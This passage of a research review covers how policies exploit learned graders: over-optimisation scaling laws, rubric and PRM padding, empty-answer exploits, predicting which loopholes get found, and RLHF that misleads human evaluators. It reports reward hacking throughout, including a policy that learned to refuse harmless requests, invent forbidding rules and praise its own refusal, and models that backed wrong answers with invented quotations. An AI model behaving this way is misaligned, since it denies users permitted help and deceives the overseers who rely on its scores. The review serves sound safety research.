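MiniMax's before-and-after account is persuasive about what went wrong, but it doesn't show which of the four steps fixed it. SU-01's good results don't show that its grader would stay reliable in a longer run, because SU-01 trained against it for only 104 steps. MiniMax took its 30 suspicious proofs from steps 200 to 250. A step isn't the same amount of training in the two systems, but a short run gives a policy less time to find a grader's weaknesses.

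Search makes the effect of training even harder to measure. For DeepSeekMath-V2, SU-01 and M3, the headline results that experts marked all came from long searches in which the model repeatedly checked its own proofs. A good result could come from a better policy, a better grader or more attempts. To isolate the effect of training, experts would have to mark a random sample of single attempts from before and after the model was trained against the grader, without knowing which were which. A few hundred proofs would be enough to detect a large improvement, and the Open Proof Corpus shows that marking more than that is feasible.

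## How reward models fail under optimisation

Having experts mark a policy's work at every training step is too expensive, so researchers studying how reward models fail often use a large, trusted model in the experts' place. The trusted model labels data to train a smaller reward model. The researchers then optimise the policy against the smaller model, recording a proxy score from that model and a reference score from the trusted one. In over-optimisation, the proxy score keeps rising while the reference score falls.

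### The standard experiment

Most later studies copy the design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to compare 100,000 pairs of chatbot replies. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those comparisons, then optimised against each proxy with best-of-N and with reinforcement learning. They measured the amount of optimisation by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence between the optimised policy and the original. For best-of-N, $\mathrm{KL}=\log N-(N-1)/N$, so $d$ depends only on the number of samples, $N$.

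Two simple curves fitted the reference scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, best-of-N would do best with about 150 samples and would lose the whole gain at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

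Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will go on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Independent normal noise in the proxy can't explain the decline, because it never makes further selection harmful.

With larger proxy reward models, the reference score peaked higher. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its reference score peaked at almost the same distance from the original policy, and the gap between its proxy and reference scores was almost the same. The KL penalty, a standard safeguard, had only the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the reference score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

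Some methods train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the reference. Smaller models relied more on length. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between drift and quality but did not fix over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

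### More labels and fresher labels

Gao and colleagues found that a proxy reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped considerably, but training on the same labels four times instead of once made no difference. They could not find a simple formula for the effect of the number of labels.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly like

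$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

The policy's permitted drift should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. Less drift than this gives up some of the available gain, and more risks over-optimisation. Collecting more labels is an expensive remedy because, ignoring constants, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises the maximum gain by only 15%.

The proof assumes that the quality of each reply is independent of the rest, so comparing two replies gives no information about any others. Reward models are useful because they generalise, so the experiments are more persuasive than the proof. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of replies, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from those labels. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The prompts were ordinary chatbot requests, so expert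 marks on proofs might follow a different curve.

Fresh labels address the shift in what the policy writes. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, with a newly trained proxy for each, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final reference score. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. Fresh labels alone may not be enough, since Ye and Benton still saw over-optimisation when their graders learned only from scores.

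### Marking down unusual solutions

If a proxy errs most on unfamiliar solutions, a system can subtract points for unfamiliarity. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) test this kind of pessimism in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features $T$ on solutions that the policy typically writes. The network's prediction $P$ should be poor when a solution is unusual, so the adjusted score is

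$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives the share of right answers when a 3-billion-parameter policy wrote up to 512 solutions per problem. The small network had learned only from GSM8K, so the other two sets of problems were new to it.

| Chosen by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
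|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. But the method in the last row ignores the reward model's score, and it nearly matches the combined method on GSM8K and beats it on the other two benchmarks. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing typical solutions. That works when the typical solution is right, as on GSM8K, but on a hard proof where only one attempt in fifty succeeds, the correct attempt may well be atypical.

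### Judges that reason before scoring

A grader that reasons about each solution before scoring it should be harder to exploit than one that scores it immediately. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored replies to general requests on a scale of 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen models learned to imitate its scores, some reasoning first and others not. Their scores then served as the reward for training three chatbot models for up to 1,200 steps.

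Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most eventually earned the top score of 9 from the training judge, while their reference scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak reference score, but neither the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

With reasoning judges, the reference score kept rising, but only if the judge had first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning:

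| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.3 | High |

Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so 100 means perfect agreement. The judge with rubrics agreed with the reference slightly better than the successful reasoning judge did, but training against the judge with rubrics failed. A developer could not have known which of the two to use from a test on a fixed set of replies.

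The high reference scores were also false. They had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, so Liu and colleagues read one policy's outputs. The policy had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and add an assessment that praised the refusal. All 100 outputs they inspected followed this pattern. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions to warn against the pattern, but the judge still gave such outputs high scores.

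The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this 8-billion-parameter policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed it above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. It scored only 39% on the harder prompts. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared replies in pairs, reached 86% there and nearly matched o3, partly by inventing extra requirements that only its own reply met.

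This was not over-optimisation by the usual definition, because the reference score never fell. But the experiment can reveal only exploits that the reference judge rejects. The small judge had to learn the reference judge's reasoning for the scores to rise together, and it most likely picked up the same weaknesses. A grader of proofs would probably detect a flat refusal but might miss a false lemma that its reference also accepts.

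An ensemble would have helped only if its members had disagreed about these outputs. Averaging the scores from GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 would not have caught them, though both models come from OpenAI and may share more weaknesses than models from different developers. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation, but in theory the errors that members share limit this reduction.

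### Rubrics in medicine and science

A rubric splits one verdict into many small ones, and a policy can exploit either the model that applies the rubric or the rubric itself. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured these two kinds of exploitation separately. The study trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to provide reference scores.

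At regular checkpoints, the researchers looked at criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and counted those that all three panel members rejected. They also tested the medical policies with HealthBench's rubrics. These are the medical results:

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini as grader | GPT-OSS-120B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% |
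| New credits that the whole panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score | Peaked at 0.293 at step 200 | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |
| Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric | −2.26 | −0.95 |

After its peak, the policy trained with the weaker grader lost 25% of its gain on HealthBench by step 450, while the scores that grader gave kept rising. Both the weaker and stronger graders wrongly gave full credit when a reply met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required statement, or covered the right topic without making the required point. For instance, if a criterion asks for a drug's dose and its daily maximum, a reply that gives only the dose might still earn full credit. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many of these errors, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both graders.

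The last row of the table concerns the rubrics themselves. Quality is scored on a seven-point scale, and the judges compared each trained policy with the original model. A fuller comparison covered the medical run with the stronger grader. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy's reply on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same three models who didn't see the rubric preferred the original model's reply on 78.4%. The trained policy's replies were more complete by 1.1 points, but less accurate by 0.9, less relevant by 1.1 and less concise by 2.9.

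About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or formatting. Only 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. Training on these rubrics made the policy's replies much longer, with more claims, including more false ones. The rubrics reproduce the familiar preference for length because each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion and seldom loses points. HealthBench also gives 76% of its weight to presence, so the rising score under the stronger grader is weaker evidence of better medical answers than it appears.

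Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding penalties for specific faults but did not test this. They tested a way to decide when to stop training. The policy writes replies with the rubric in view, and a program compares how probable those replies are with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. This measure tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and in all four runs it gave a stopping step within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Since it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, it probably can't detect that the rubric is incomplete. Each setting had only one training run.

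Stronger graders have helped elsewhere too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a coding experiment in which training reached a reward of 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter one. But it also cites a grader that rejected 68% of wrong solutions from a weak model and only 17% of those from a stronger model. As a policy improves, its developer may therefore have to keep improving the grader to catch the same share of wrong solutions.

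An easier way to strengthen a grader is to have a program check whatever can be checked exactly. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) did this for *Gaia2*, a benchmark of tasks on a simulated phone. A program checks details such as which contact an assistant messaged, and a language model judges only the flexible parts, such as the wording. In a test on 450 hand-labelled attempts, 99% of those this combination accepted were correct, compared with 53% of those a language model accepted on its own. The attempts did not come from a policy trained against the checker, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the checker would withstand such training.

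### Padding with safe content

In all these experiments the reference is itself a model that can err. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this by choosing a task on which a program can compute the true score. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and earlier violations. The policy must name the features that led to the decision. Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations, the program can work out exactly which features matter in each case. The true score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of necessary features that the policy cites), with deductions for overlong answers and wrong decisions.

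They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps with this exact score and with several flawed versions of it. The policy's true score started at 0.731.

| Training reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| A language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| Exact score with random errors on 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Exact score with random errors on 15% of features | 0.678 and 0.648 |
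| Right decision only | 0.714 |
| Recall only | 0.692 |
| Cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |

Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two runs. Under the reward in the last row, the proxy score reached 0.940 in the first run while the true score fell to 0.667, because the policy had learned to cite nearly everything. If three features settle a decision and an answer lists eight, including those three, the list is sufficient and gets full marks on the proxy, but its true score is only about 0.55. Rewarding recall alone had the same effect. The exact score differs from recall mainly by also counting precision, so the gap between 0.692 and the top row shows how much it helps to penalise irrelevant content.

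Rewarding only the right decision failed for another reason. Almost every answer soon earned the full reward, which left no differences in reward to compare, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

The researchers also audited each grader before training, using explanations of known quality. They recorded how often the grader preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to overrate or underrate them. At the same rate of wrong preferences, graders that overrated did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated. The researchers advise leaning towards strictness when a choice has to be made, but strict graders can also do harm. Random errors on 15% of features made the grader underrate explanations on average, and left the policy about as bad as padding did.

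The audit predicted the type of failure better than its size. In all ten further runs, which used different software and models, the sufficiency reward lowered the true score relative to exact training, clearly in seven of them. The loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs. Five planned attempts to explain the difference failed.

A PRM invites padding in much the same way if training adds up its step scores. Every step that earns a positive score raises the total, and the safest way to earn one is to restate the problem or repeat something already established. Suppose a policy adds ten safe steps, each scored 0.95, to a three-step solution whose steps score 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4:

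| Rule for combining scores | Original solution | With ten safe steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.25 | 11.75 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The weak step is still there, but the sum has grown fivefold. If the score is the minimum instead, extra steps can't raise it, so the policy has to change the weakest step. Ideally it repairs that step, but it can also leave it out or merge it into a longer step that the PRM scores higher. The product even penalises padding, because it is biased against long solutions.

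Training can also reward the *change* in the PRM's score at each step. If $r_0$ is the score before the first step, these rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{K}(r_t-r_{t-1})=r_K-r_0,$$

so a detour that ends at the same score earns nothing. This suits PRMs whose scores estimate the chance of eventual success. The total then depends on the last score alone, and a policy that can inflate that one score wins everything.

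The arithmetic shows which incentives each rule removes, but not how much hacking remains. Two results in the survey by Gupta and Joshi suggest that a good deal would remain. In one study, 43% of the reward that a policy had gained from a PRM vanished when the researchers rephrased the policy's solutions, which means that much of the gain had come from wording. In another, training against a PRM cut a small model's accuracy on GSM8K from 71% to 31%. That PRM gave one reward per solution, so summing step rewards can't have caused the drop.

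### Empty and template answers

The crudest exploits contain no reasoning. Some language-model graders accept a single punctuation mark, a stock opening phrase or a bare claim to be correct, even when given the right answer for comparison. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which 94% of a policy's outputs shrank to the same opening phrase. In another study, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty answers and within about 170 steps. Graders that output only a score were less vulnerable to these exploits than those that write an analysis, so reasoning doesn't protect a grader from every exploit.

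A grader can have a flaw that no policy ever finds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, set out to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a pattern only if the policy sometimes writes it and the grader rewards it. They therefore multiply the two rates:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times\text{FPR},$$

where $N$ is the number of solutions per training step, $p$ the share that show the pattern and FPR the rate at which the grader accepts it. With 256 solutions per step, a pattern in 4% of solutions that the grader accepts half the time earns about five rewards a step. A pattern that it accepts 90% of the time, but that appears in only 0.3% of solutions, earns fewer than one. The policy should find the more common pattern first, even though the grader is more easily fooled by the rare one.

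They tested this on 14 known patterns, using a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven graders that compared answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer. The policy came to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in six runs, and the policy's own habits alone identified it in two. A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. Of two related graders, policies exploited the more accurate one in all three runs on hard problems and the other in just one.

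All 12 cases occurred on hard problems. In GRPO, a solution's reward counts for more when few others in its group succeed. For a group of eight in which the grader accepts a share $q$, an accepted solution receives an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

This is 1.9 when the grader accepts 20% of solutions and 0.7 when it accepts 64%, which were typical rates on the hard and easy problems respectively. On a hard problem, an exploit may be the only way to earn a reward, so fooling a learned grader benefits a policy most on the problems where developers most want to use one.

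Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the pattern a policy had exploited, but this delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps because the policy exploited another pattern instead. Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once a pattern has taken over, another that the grader accepts more often can replace it.

The researchers had to plant the patterns to get these results. The original policy produced one of them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and runs without planting showed no exploitation within 300 steps. In the main runs, about a quarter of the examples used to prepare the policy contained a planted pattern. Six later runs planted two patterns in under 4% of the examples, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six. The method also needs a list of patterns to look for, so it could not have anticipated the invented rules that Liu and colleagues found after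 about a thousand steps, which nobody had thought to measure.

### Persuading human evaluators

A policy that learns to satisfy an imitation of human judgement might also learn to mislead real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported exactly this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong work:

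| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct work barely changed. When answering questions about passages, the trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and backed them with invented or selective quotations. Their wrong programs were harder to read, yet often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards had made the models more misleading.

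Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. Evaluators in the original study did accept more wrong work, so it still shows that a policy trained on a badly flawed reward can fool people who are short of time, but it is weak evidence that well-built training does the same. In a LessWrong post about their review, the critics say they don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. One corrected experiment can't establish how often a policy acts on that incentive, particularly when experts have hours to read a proof instead of minutes.
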